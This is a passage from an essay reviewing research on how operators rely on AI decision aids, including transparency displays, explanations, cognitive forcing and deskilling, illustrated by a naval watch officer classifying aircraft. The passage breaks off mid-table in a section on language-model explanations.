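A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 95 per cent of airliners send a civilian code, but so do 5 per cent of other aircraft. An airliner is 19 times as likely as another aircraft to send the code, so the code's weight for "airliner" is +1.28, the base-10 logarithm of 19. If 10 per cent of airliners fail to answer the radio, compared with 80 per cent of other aircraft, silence has a weight of −0.90. If the two signs are independent, the officer can add the weights to get +0.38, which means the combined evidence is about 2.4 times as likely from an airliner as from another aircraft.

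The operator could see from the weights that the silence is worrying but the code outweighs it, whereas the single label "hostile" would hide both. The weights leave out how common airliners are. If the area has fifty airliners for every aircraft of another kind, the odds that this is an airliner are about 119 to 1. She has to allow for that herself unless the display does it.

In a controlled experiment, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared showing evidence for and against each hypothesis with giving the usual recommendation and with giving explanations but no recommendation. Showing the evidence led to more accurate decisions than recommendations did and reduced over-reliance, but slightly increased under-reliance. That trade-off is worthwhile if the aid's errors are dangerous, but not if the aid is nearly always right. Participants took no longer to decide.

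A second test was less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants saw the evidence on an option only if they asked for it. They made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly. This is a serious problem for Miller's proposal, which can't improve decisions if people don't look at the evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may like the ease of a recommendation.

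More recent work has tested related designs instead of repeating that comparison. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many AI systems recommend sepsis treatments, but hospitals have adopted none of them, partly because the recommendations don't fit the way doctors already decide. The researchers built displays from eight kinds of information, such as unusual features of the case and what other clinicians had done, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they used them on difficult cases. Some information helped the physicians resolve contradictions, and some led them to consider alternatives. They valued information that was new to them and suited what they were trying to do at that moment. The study doesn't show whether the displays would improve patients' outcomes.

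Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that added no evidence of its own. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and took notes. When asked, a language model summarised the notes, then prompted participants to state their priorities or what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, this support made decisions more accurate and people more confident, especially when the order of the facts gave no clue about when to stop looking. The comparison group had no help, so the experiments don't show whether a summary would beat a recommendation.

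None of these studies gave participants forty other things to do at the same time. The watch officer would need twenty minutes to read the evidence on two hypotheses for each of forty aircraft, at fifteen seconds per answer. Reading only the forty labels, at five seconds each, would take a little over three minutes. She can't examine the evidence on every aircraft, but she could do so for the few she might fire on. For those, an aid could show the strongest evidence against the label beside it, without waiting for her to ask.

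### How experienced commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they rarely compared alternatives to pick the best. A commander would recognise a fire as a familiar kind, and a workable response would come to mind with it. He would imagine carrying it out at that particular building. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he moved on to another only if he couldn't fix it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Commanders who work this way consider options one at a time and look for the first that will do, so a long list of options to compare doesn't match how they decide.

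A list of twenty courses of action gives such a commander little of what he wants. It also creates work, because comparing every option with every other takes three comparisons for three options, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Software in Air Force trials has produced thousands of options, too many for any staff to compare in pairs, so in practice the rule that ranks or filters the list largely determines the choice. Someone on the staff needs to know which criteria that rule uses. If it favours speed and ignores fuel, a slower plan that leaves enough fuel to get home may not appear on the first screen.

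Klein's account suggests using the same computing power instead to test the plan the commander already has in mind. One of the displays that Sivaraman and colleagues built does something like this. The physician selects a treatment plan, and the display updates its estimate of the risk that the patient will need a further drug and shows how often similar patients received that plan. A staff officer could similarly enter a route and see where the fuel would run out. She would have one consequence to consider while she is already imagining the plan.

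There are good reasons not to rely on recognition alone. Klein's evidence comes largely from people's recollections, and it shows how experts decide but not whether they decide well. Recognition can also go badly wrong. The Vincennes crew mistakenly recognised an attack, and some of them then heard or read the altitude to fit it. An officer in that position needs to see what doesn't fit, such as an aircraft that is climbing when an attacker would be expected to dive. A new officer, or an experienced one facing something unfamiliar, may have no pattern to recognise, and a short list of clearly different options could be very useful to her.

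### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to make people think is to ask for their decision first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who had to change the ingredients of meals to reduce the carbohydrates. In one version, participants made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. In others, they had to request the suggestion or wait for it. The paper calls these designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever the AI suggests.

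Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Cognitive forcing had a greater benefit for people who generally enjoy effortful thinking, so it may be least effective for the operators who need it most.

The dislike matters because operators can get round a step that annoys them. A watch officer who has to enter a judgement before she sees the label can type "unknown" every time, and the record will show an independent judgement that she never made. So an armed force can't ignore user ratings entirely, even though they are a poor guide to which design works best.

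Deciding first may also lead operators to reject advice they should accept. Sivaraman and colleagues note that a second opinion can fail to influence experts when it arrives after they have made up their minds. The officer who has just entered "hostile" now has a judgement to defend. Whether the method helps therefore depends on whether operators in that setting mostly accept too much advice or reject too much. A unit could find out by recording first and final decisions in exercises where the right answer is known. A unit that adopts the method should use it where there is time and the action can't be undone. Approving a planned strike usually meets both conditions, but an incoming missile leaves no time to decide first.

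### Does good advice erode skill?

The strongest recent evidence that aids erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the video. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

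The doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes don't explain the result. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations per doctor. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors might have kept the skill but paid less attention when the marks they had come to expect were missing. If so, a reminder might fix the problem more easily than retraining.

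The AI in the study, which is often cited against recommendations, only pointed at things on a screen and left the doctor to judge what each one was and whether to remove it. If the decline is real, help with finding and analysing information can also weaken a skill, and replacing recommendations with evidence would not be enough to protect that skill. The watch officer might lose the ability to classify aircraft under any of the three designs, because all of them do some of the looking for her.

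*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about cause, though it concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one. In its experiment, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help instead of the answer did 127 per cent better in practice than those without a chatbot, and about as well in the exam. So it may matter a good deal to a trainee officer whether the aid gives her the label or prompts her to interpret the aircraft's speed and height.

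Neither study followed anyone for years, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 synthesis can't establish how working with AI affects how well people retain skills. Nobody has shown that a military aid causes this kind of loss, but the officer would be unlikely to notice if it did. Detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland takes roughly eight hundred cases before the aid arrives and eight hundred after. One officer won't encounter that many ambiguous aircraft, and she often won't learn whether she classified them correctly. To detect a loss, a navy would have to pool scores from many crews who regularly classify simulated aircraft with the aid switched off, starting before the aid arrives.

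## How much of its reasoning should the aid show while the operator is working?

The watch officer needs to see some of the aid's reasoning to judge its recommendation, but reading about one aircraft leaves her less time for the other thirty-nine. An aid's transparency is what it displays during the task about its aims, reasoning, forecasts and limits. The National Academies committee distinguishes this from an explanation, which looks back at why the system produced a particular output. It expects people doing fast military work to decide mainly from the live display, while explanations help them understand the system better next time. The committee also reports a more pessimistic view, that operators in combat will be too busy to evaluate an AI system at all. They would instead have to learn how it behaves from training and briefings beforehand, or from reviews afterwards.

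### The SAT model

Much of the research follows the US Army Research Laboratory's three-level model, called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds the model on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applying them to what an operator needs to know about the software agent as well as about the world around it.

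| Level | What the display shows | What the officer would see beside the descending aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1: aims and actions | The aid's current state, its goal and the action it proposes | "Protecting own ship. Aircraft labelled hostile. Prepare to fire." |
| 2: reasoning | Why it proposes that action, and the constraints it took into account | "Descending, off the airliner route, no answer to two radio calls. Civilian code discounted: it can be faked." |
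| 3: forecasts and uncertainty | What it expects to happen, how likely the action is to succeed, and what it is unsure of | "In range of the ship in three minutes. Uncertain: second radar lost 40 seconds ago, so height may be out of date." |

With level 1 alone, the officer has no basis for judging the recommendation. Level 2 shows her that the aid has discounted the civilian code, and she may disagree with that. Level 3 gives her a reason to check the height again, because the claim that the aircraft is descending depends on it.

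In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels of transparency. They suggest that the proposed action and the forecast may be enough when time is short. The officer would then read "prepare to fire" and "in range in three minutes" without the reasons. That would save time, but she wouldn't learn that the aid had discounted the civilian code. Experimenters have typically added the levels in order, so their results don't show whether an operator can safely skip level 2, the reasons.

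Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to make people trust an agent more. A good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less, so a rise in trust doesn't show that a display works.

Counting correct acceptances and correct rejections is a better test, but it misses one mistake on Chen and colleagues' list, in which the operator rejects wrong advice and then takes a different wrong action. For example, the aid might tell the officer to ignore an aircraft that she should warn off, and she might prepare to fire on it instead. Experiments with only two options can't detect this mistake, because anyone who rejects the wrong option has chosen the right one.

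### What reasons and uncertainty added

Some of the same researchers later tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on a series of missions. For each mission, an agent proposed its top recommendation, Plan A, and an alternative, Plan B. Participants had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against what the commander wanted. Before each mission, they received four intelligence messages, only two of which mattered.

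Every participant used three versions of the display. The level 1 version showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges varied in size and colour by factor. The fullest version added a statement of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", and made the matching wedge or vehicle symbol see-through.

| Information added | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
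|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (level 1 to levels 1 and 2) | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty (levels 1 and 2 to all three) | +2% | +14% |

The National Academies committee quotes these figures from the paper without specifying whether they are percentage points or relative increases. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives two of the underlying rates. Participants correctly accepted 87 per cent of good advice when they saw the reasons and 89 per cent when they also saw the uncertainty. That two-point gap suggests the other figures are probably percentage points too, although a relative increase from 87 to 89 would also round to 2 per cent. The difference hardly matters for correct acceptance, since the rate at level 1 was about 76 per cent if the figures are percentage points and 78 per cent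 if they are relative increases. It could matter more for correct rejection. If people rejected half the bad advice at level 1, a relative increase of 12 per cent would be only six percentage points.

The agent's reasons helped people both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice, while its statements of uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad advice. That makes sense, because a participant who reads that the agent doesn't know how fog will affect speed has something specific to check. Participants took no longer to respond and did not report a higher workload. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no such benefit from stating a level of confidence.

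The SAT model puts both forecasts and uncertainty in level 3, but the fullest version of this display added only uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding forecasts. Bhaskara describes a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues that separated the two. Participants who watched an autonomous robot travel along a route with obstacles understood the situation better when the display showed the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes, but that benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. In another 2016 study that Bhaskara reviews, Stowers and colleagues found that participants rated a display as less usable once it included uncertainty. Bhaskara concludes that the fullest display is not always the best, and that too much information may overwhelm the operator.

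### An hour-old report of fog

Showing an operator even one additional line of information can do harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while also watching for threats. When the route had a possible problem, an agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third saw both of these and when the agent had received the information, for example "Time of Report: 1 [h]".

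In the first experiment, participants knew about possible events on their current route but nothing about the detour. Those who saw the agent's reasons were less complacent, which the researchers measured partly by counting how often people accepted wrong recommendations. Seeing the time of the report, however, encouraged complacency, worsened performance and left people's trust less well matched to how trustworthy the agent was.

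In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons made little difference to complacency. Showing the time of the report again seemed to encourage complacency, and people who saw the time made worse decisions more quickly. In a dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) reports that people with more information about the routes rejected more recommendations, however much of its reasoning the agent showed.

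This result is awkward because the age of a report seems like something an operator should see. Wright and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened since, and the time alone doesn't help the operator decide which. A line such as "fog report one hour old, may have cleared" would tell her what the age means for her decision. The experiments didn't test a line like that, so we can only guess whether it would have kept people alert.

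### More right decisions, but no more errors caught

Transparency can also make people agree with an aid more often, whether or not it is right. Bhaskara and colleagues found this in a 2021 experiment on managing several unmanned vehicles. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that used much the same task. Participants chose which of two vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an aid that was sometimes wrong. When the display showed more of the aid's reasoning, they accepted more good advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. But they rejected no more of the bad advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

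The officer's overall score can improve even if she accepts as many wrong recommendations as before. Suppose her aid is right 75 per cent of the time, so 150 of its 200 recommendations are right and 50 are wrong. She accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. With a new display, she accepts 96 per cent of the right ones but still rejects half of the wrong ones. Her correct decisions rise from 160 to 169, while the number of wrong recommendations she accepts stays at 25.

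| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 150) | 135 | 144 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 50) | 25 | 25 |
| Right decisions (of 200) | 160 (80%) | 169 (84.5%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 25 | 25 |

She makes nine more right decisions but still follows half of the wrong advice, which accounts for 25 of her 31 remaining mistakes. A different display might leave her correct acceptance at 90 per cent but raise her correct rejection from 50 to 68 per cent. Her overall accuracy would also be 84.5 per cent, but she would follow only 16 pieces of wrong advice instead of 25. If the wrong advice is to fire on an airliner, she should much prefer the second display. The two displays would score the same in an evaluation that reports only overall accuracy.

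The statistics in these papers can hide the same thing. Researchers often summarise acceptances and rejections with two numbers from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and the criterion, or c, measures how far she leans towards agreeing. If A is the share of right advice she accepts and W the share of wrong advice she accepts, then

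d′ = z(A) − z(W)  and  c = −½ [z(A) + z(W)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. With the old display A is 0.90 and W is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. With the new one A is 0.96, so d′ rises to 1.75 and c falls to −0.88. The negative sign means that she leans towards agreeing, and she now leans further. Her sensitivity has improved by more than a third, and the improvement is real, since she accepts more good advice without accepting more bad. But a reader who sees only that sensitivity rose might easily think that she was catching more of the aid's errors. In the pooled analysis, too, the gain in sensitivity came from accepting good advice.

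Mercado and colleagues did find an improvement in rejecting bad advice, and the displays may explain the difference. Their display showed what the agent was unsure of. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments, the aid sometimes failed to take account of a condition such as rain, and the only sign of this was a symbol missing from a bar chart, which participants had to compare with the map to notice. Operators can act on a weakness much more easily when the aid states it than when they have to find it themselves. If Mercado and colleagues' figures are percentage points, their uncertainty display would add about 5 points to overall accuracy for an aid that is right 75 per cent of the time, with 3.5 of those points coming from rejecting wrong advice. However, an aid can state only the weaknesses it can detect, and the National Academies committee particularly wants research on systems that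 don't detect when they have reached their limits.

### Is it the reasoning or just more information?

Displays that show an agent's reasoning often also contain facts about the task. For example, the agent in Stowers and colleagues' study told participants which aircraft was the fastest, which would help anyone choosing an aircraft, even without a recommendation. So people might do better with such a display because they know more about the task, without using it to check the agent.

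Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tried to separate the two. They asked 142 students to pick the better of two vehicles for each of 120 missions, judging by travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed from mission to mission, and conditions along the route, such as traffic, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. Everyone saw this information on the screen, and one group saw nothing more. A second group also saw bar charts of the scores the system had calculated. A third saw the charts and the working behind them, with a symbol and a number for each condition the system had counted. Every student received a recommendation on half the missions, and it was right 82.5 per cent of the time.

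Recommendations raised accuracy from 85 to 89 per cent. When participants had a recommendation, those who also saw charts chose better than those who did not, and got 91 per cent right, but the charts made no significant difference when there was no recommendation. People seem to have used the charts to check the advice, since charts that were useful simply as information about the task should also have helped those choosing for themselves.

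The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The charts did not help significantly more with a recommendation than without one (p = 0.28), which is the direct test. They also contained no new facts, only the system's calculations from data that everyone could already see, so the experiment can't rule out that new facts explain the gains in other studies. Wright and colleagues' convoy study suggests that they sometimes do, since RoboLeader's reasons made little difference once participants knew about both routes.

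Gegoff and colleagues also checked whether recommendations make people examine the rest of the screen less carefully. After each mission, participants who had seen charts judged whether the information in them was accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one. Critics of recommendations would predict a drop, and this one was statistically significant but very small.

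People who saw the aid's working as well as the charts were faster than people who saw only the charts, and they found the task less demanding.

| Display | Average time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No charts | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Charts of the calculated scores | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Charts and the working behind them | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols, which people could take in quickly. Another likely reason is that people who see the working can look for the missing item instead of redoing the sum, as they would have to if they saw only a total. On this evidence, a single threat score of 82 out of 100 would be a poor way to justify the label "hostile", because the officer could not quickly check it or safely ignore it. It would be better to show her the three or four observations that produced the score and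 how much each contributed. Designers can do this easily for an aid that adds up a few factors, but a deep-learning model has no short list of steps to display.

### Workload and the time it takes to understand

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with transparency because operators would have more to read, but hoped that compact graphics and ready-made forecasts would offset some of the increase. Most studies since have found no increase. The National Academies committee cites one study in which showing uncertainty raised workload, and five in which workload did not rise with transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large average benefit to accuracy and a medium one to speed. People also became more dependent on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

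Most of the workload figures come from questionnaires about how demanding the task felt, so these findings need some care. An operator can feel comfortable while she misses something on another screen. Wright's dissertation is only partly reassuring, because participants who saw RoboLeader's reasons appeared to do better at their secondary task in the first experiment but not in the second. Tatasciore and colleagues also report that, in earlier studies, transparency did not protect people's decisions from the effects of high time pressure or simultaneous tasks.

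In the study closest to the watch officer's work, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional navigators to interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing. The navigators worked through sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, with four versions of the display that showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers had observed and interviewed eleven navigators and developed the display in workshops with five, according to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

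More transparency gave the navigators better situation awareness without adding to their workload. They normally understood less in heavy traffic, but a transparent display removed that disadvantage for comprehension, Endsley's second level of situation awareness. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical.

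The tasks were different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiments in which transparency left decision times unchanged or shortened them. A student choosing between two vehicles has to work out the scores anyway, and a display of the aid's working can do part of that for her. The navigators had to understand what a machine was going to do rather than make a choice, so showing its reasons gave them more to take in.

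Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, found a similar trade-off between accuracy and speed in simulated searches for a missing person. Participants worked with software that modelled where the person might have gone and planned the flights of search drones. They made their most accurate but slowest decisions with the most detailed display. Their transparency ratings rose as Wang added detail, up to a point, and then fell.

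How much detail the aid should show depends on how much time the operator has. The officer with the descending aircraft has three minutes before it comes within range. She can spend ten more seconds reading why the aid calls it hostile, and doing so could prevent a disaster. If she had only thirty seconds to respond to a missile, reading for ten would use a third of her time.

### Layers and detail on demand

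One option is to always show the officer the label and the recommendation, and let her bring up the reasons with one touch. In 2022 the National Academies committee listed as an open question whether a system should show such information continuously, in sequence or on demand.

Vered and colleagues compared two of those options in 2020. Some participants could request information about an agent's reasoning when they wanted it, while others had to step through all of it in a fixed order. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe the results, people who could choose asked for the fuller information on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and trusted the agent more than those who had to step through everything, and were about as accurate. Stepping through everything is rather tedious, though, so the comparison doesn't show whether detail on demand is better than a well-designed display that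 is always visible.

Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first, 73 students did some missions with a sparse display, some with a full one and some with whichever of the two they chose. When they could choose, they picked the full display on only 39 per cent of missions, although it caused no delay and added little clutter, and twelve never picked it. In the second experiment, 88 students started each mission that offered a choice with the sparse display and could click a button at any time to open the full one. They did so on 43 per cent of those missions, and 21 never did.

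Being able to choose did not make people more accurate than either fixed display, and in the first experiment it increased their workload. Choice may have failed to improve accuracy partly because the full display did not reliably improve sensitivity in these two experiments even when it was always on, though it had in the group's earlier work. Students with a couple of hours' practice may also use such a display differently from trained operators.

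In the first experiment, the students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. The missions for which they chose the full display had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the others, so they looked for help when they expected to need it. But they chose it about as often on missions marked low-risk (37 per cent) as on those marked high-risk (40 per cent), where a mistake cost them more of their bonus. The difference was not significant.

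That is a serious weakness for a military display, because the decision that looks easy may be the one with the worst consequences. The officer might open the reasons for a puzzling aircraft that she only has to call on the radio, but not for one that seems plainly hostile and that she is about to shoot at. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people how difficult each case is, perhaps based on their own past performance, but such an indicator would still not flag a case that looks easy and has grave consequences.

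The system could also choose the amount of detail. In a second study, Wang tested a display that adjusted its level of detail to the participant's current trust in the software. People came to trust it about as quickly, and about as much, as the version that always showed everything, and they had less to read. But trust is a poor goal here, because an operator whose trust is growing may be the one who most needs to see a reason for doubt.

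The action the aid recommends would be a better trigger for showing reasons. For a radio call, the officer would see the label and could open the reasons. For "prepare to fire", the reasons would already be open, starting with the facts that count against the recommendation, such as the civilian code and the lost radar. In both cases, the detailed working could stay behind a button. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, but it fits their findings. People often left optional detail closed, and Mercado and colleagues' participants rejected more bad advice when the display showed what the agent was unsure of.

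## Do explanations help operators catch the aid's mistakes?

After the watch officer opens the reasons for the label "hostile", she still has to work out whether the label is right. Early aids such as MYCIN, a medical program that the National Academies committee describes, could explain a conclusion by retracing the rules that led to it. Deep-learning models have no such rules, so developers have devised other kinds of explanation.

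| Kind of explanation | What the officer might read | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Factors that weighed most | "Descent 45%, radio silence 35%, off route 20%" | Whether each observation is true, but not whether the weights make sense |
| Similar past cases | "Closest matches: 12 earlier tracks, 11 of them hostile" | Whether those tracks really resemble this one |
| What would have changed the answer | "Label would be 'airliner' if the aircraft were climbing" | Whether it is climbing |
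| Cited sources | "Height from own radar, 40 seconds ago", with a link | The radar record |
| A language model's written reasoning | "The aircraft has left the airway, is descending and has ignored two calls, which suggests an attack" | Each claim in turn, if she has time |

All five could accompany the same label, whether it is right or wrong, but they differ in how much work the officer has to do to tell which it is.

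### Explanations that persuade

People who favour explanations hope that an operator will notice a bad reason and reject the advice. Early experiments are weak evidence for this. People made better decisions when the AI explained its recommendations, but the AI was usually much better at the task than they were, so anything that made them agree with it would have raised their scores. In one experiment on house prices, people's guesses were off by $331,000 on average, and by $232,000 with a model's help. The model alone was off by $200,000.

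In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by choosing examples on which the AI and people were right about equally often. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people who had passed a screening test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or sentences in the reviews or a short written argument for the reasoning questions.

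Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence got 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words it was based on got 88 per cent. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people agree with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

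On the book reviews, explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and they learned the right answer after each review, so they may have stopped trusting the AI. But the watch officer often won't find out whether the aircraft she ignored was an airliner.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as intended, but they did not become significantly more accurate, perhaps because doubting the AI's answer did not tell them the right one.

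### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80 per cent of the mazes. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

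On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance. Tracing a line and looking for a crossed wall is far less work than solving a maze of that size. When the AI gave its route as a list of words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the fifteen people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

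These are among the most encouraging results on explanations, but the task was unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake that anyone could recognise. By contrast, when an aid mistakes an airliner for an attacker, the reasons it gives may all be true, because an airliner can also descend and fail to answer its radio.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper lists 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

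Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations people could verify, and the studies' results were already public. Their theory would be circular if "verifiable" just meant that the explanation had helped people. The maze studies are better evidence because they varied how easy the explanation was to check while keeping the task the same.

The same format can allow verification in one task and not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to confirm that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Similarly, the officer can use a live altitude reading to check whether the aircraft is descending, but "Radio silence 35%" shows her only how the aid weighed the silence, not whether the silence means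 an attack.

An operator who finds an error in an explanation may still not know whether the aid's conclusion is wrong. If a route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Likewise, if the officer finds that the altitude is out of date, she has lost a reason to call the aircraft hostile but has not shown that it is harmless. She might reject a correct label because one of the reasons for it was bad. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to identify the aircraft from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

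A choice between plans is harder to verify because the operator has to compare them. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that has to name the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would. By the same logic, a staff officer judging a recommended course of action needs fuel and timing figures for the alternatives as well.

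### When is a check worth making?

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A simple inequality captures the idea. Checking pays when

(1 − c) × q × L > k

where c is the chance that the advice is right, q is the chance that a check exposes an error if there is one, L is the loss that catching the error avoids, and k is the cost of checking. The loss and the cost need the same unit, such as seconds of the officer's time.

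Suppose the aid labels 95 per cent of routine aircraft correctly, and a wrong label causes the officer ten minutes (600 seconds) of extra work later. Checking a label against the radar data takes her 50 seconds and exposes 60 per cent of errors. On average, a check saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × 600 = 18 seconds, so it isn't worth the 50 seconds it takes. An explanation can change that calculation in several ways.

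| What the officer has | Chance of exposing an error (q) | Cost of checking (k) | Average saving | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label alone | 60% | 50 seconds | 18 seconds | No |
| An explanation that opens the right radar record | 60% | 15 seconds | 18 seconds | Yes |
| An explanation that exposes more errors but takes as long to check | 90% | 50 seconds | 27 seconds | No |
| A smooth paragraph that makes errors look reasonable | 20% | 15 seconds | 6 seconds | No |

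The maze studies changed one or more of these quantities at a time. A drawn route reduced k, most of all in the largest mazes, while written directions kept it high. Changing the colour raised q, probably to almost 100 per cent, and the bigger bonus raised L.

The inequality also gives the reliability above which checking is no longer worthwhile, c = 1 − k/(qL). The officer should stop checking routine aircraft once the aid is right more than about 86 per cent of the time if she has only the label, or about 96 per cent if she has the explanation that opens the radar record. Making checks easier therefore matters more as aids improve.

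When the aid recommends firing, L is so large that almost any check is worth making if there is time for it. Suppose the officer counted shooting down an airliner as a loss of only a million seconds, or about twelve days' work, which is far too low. Even if the aid were right 99.9 per cent of the time, a check that exposes one error in five would still be worth 200 seconds of her time. But if the check takes longer than the time left to respond to a missile, she could lose the ship.

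The inequality leaves out the chance that a check makes her reject good advice. If checking made her reject 2 per cent of the right labels, and she also lost 600 seconds to each mistake, she would lose an average of 11.4 seconds per check. The 18-second saving would shrink to 6.6 seconds, less than the 15 seconds the check takes. An explanation that often looks wrong when the answer is right can therefore do harm even if it is very quick to read.

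People don't do this calculation while they work, and they don't reliably take more care when the stakes are higher. The maze solvers took more care when more money was at stake, but the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study did not open the fuller display significantly more often on high-risk missions.

### Explanations from language models

Language models explain almost every answer, even when the user doesn't ask. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these explanations affect people's reliance on the answers. The researchers gave 308 people two-choice questions that most people get wrong, along with answers attributed to a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation,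 links to three sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
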